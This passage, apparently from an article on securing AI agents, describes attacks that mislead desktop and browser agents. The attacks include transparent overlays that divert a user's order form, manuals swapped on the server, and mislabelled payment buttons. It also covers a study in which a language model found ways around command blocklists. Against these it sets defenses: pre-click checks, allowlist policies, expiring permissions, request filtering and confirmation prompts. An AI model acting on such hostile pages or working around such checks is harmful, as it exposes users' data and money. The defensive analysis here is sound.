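Screenshots can't reveal every change. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click in ten desktop tasks. Xu's defense checks the screen and the list of open windows for changes just before the click. It blocked all 180 attacks that used visible pop-ups or windows, but almost none of those that placed a transparent layer over a web page. That layer sent the user's order form to the attacker without changing any pixels. The attacker in these tests could already run software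 on the user's computer, but a website's owner could put a similar layer on the site's own pages.

A check of the page's code may find a transparent layer, but it can't detect changes on the server. If the manual behind a link on the supplier's page has just changed but the link's address hasn't, nothing on the open page is different, so the check allows the click. The software has to scan the manual when it arrives.

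Browser makers could close the remaining 0.13-second gap. Jiang and colleagues propose a command that briefly freezes part of a page while the agent acts on it. They also propose letting an agent attach a condition to a click, such as the button's identity, so the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. Browsers don't offer either feature in a general form.

### Limiting what a page can trigger

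If every check of the content fails, the harm depends on what the assistant can do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on securing agents' actions, including ways to restrict them.

One system in the survey, the Open Agent Passport, checks each tool call against a fixed policy before running it. With a strict policy, the attackers' success rate in its evaluation fell from 74.6% to 0%. This result depends on a sensible policy and on attackers being unable to tamper with the system. Rashidi points out that researchers studying such systems generally assume the policy is correct.

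The policy is safer if it lists what the assistant may do rather than what it may not. Researchers in another study collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists had weaknesses, depending on the type of workaround. For the maintenance assistant, permission to email three named colleagues would be more reliable than a list of suspicious addresses.

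Permissions can also expire. A system called PORTICO gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. If an engineer asked the assistant to email a report and then asked how to update a controller, the assistant would no longer have permission to send email when it read the supplier's page.

ceLLMate, a system for browser agents, applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites. A malicious page can put any label on a button, so one marked "Continue" may submit a payment. The payment still requires a request to the website, and ceLLMate can block that request regardless of the label.

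Some tasks require payments or messages to strangers, so a complete ban would make the assistant useless for them. The software can ask the user to confirm these actions instead. The confirmation should show the recipient and amount from the request the software is about to send, rather than from the model's summary, because a changed page could mislead the model into writing a false one. After the user agrees, the software should send exactly that request. If the price rises from $500 to $700 in the meantime, it should ask again.

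Frequent requests for confirmation can weaken this protection, because people may start approving them without reading. A review of 290 public reports of agents misusing files found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access and constantly approving its actions. The review proposes letting agents make changes that users can inspect and undo. This would work for most file edits, so confirmations could be reserved for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending the plant's service records to an outside address.
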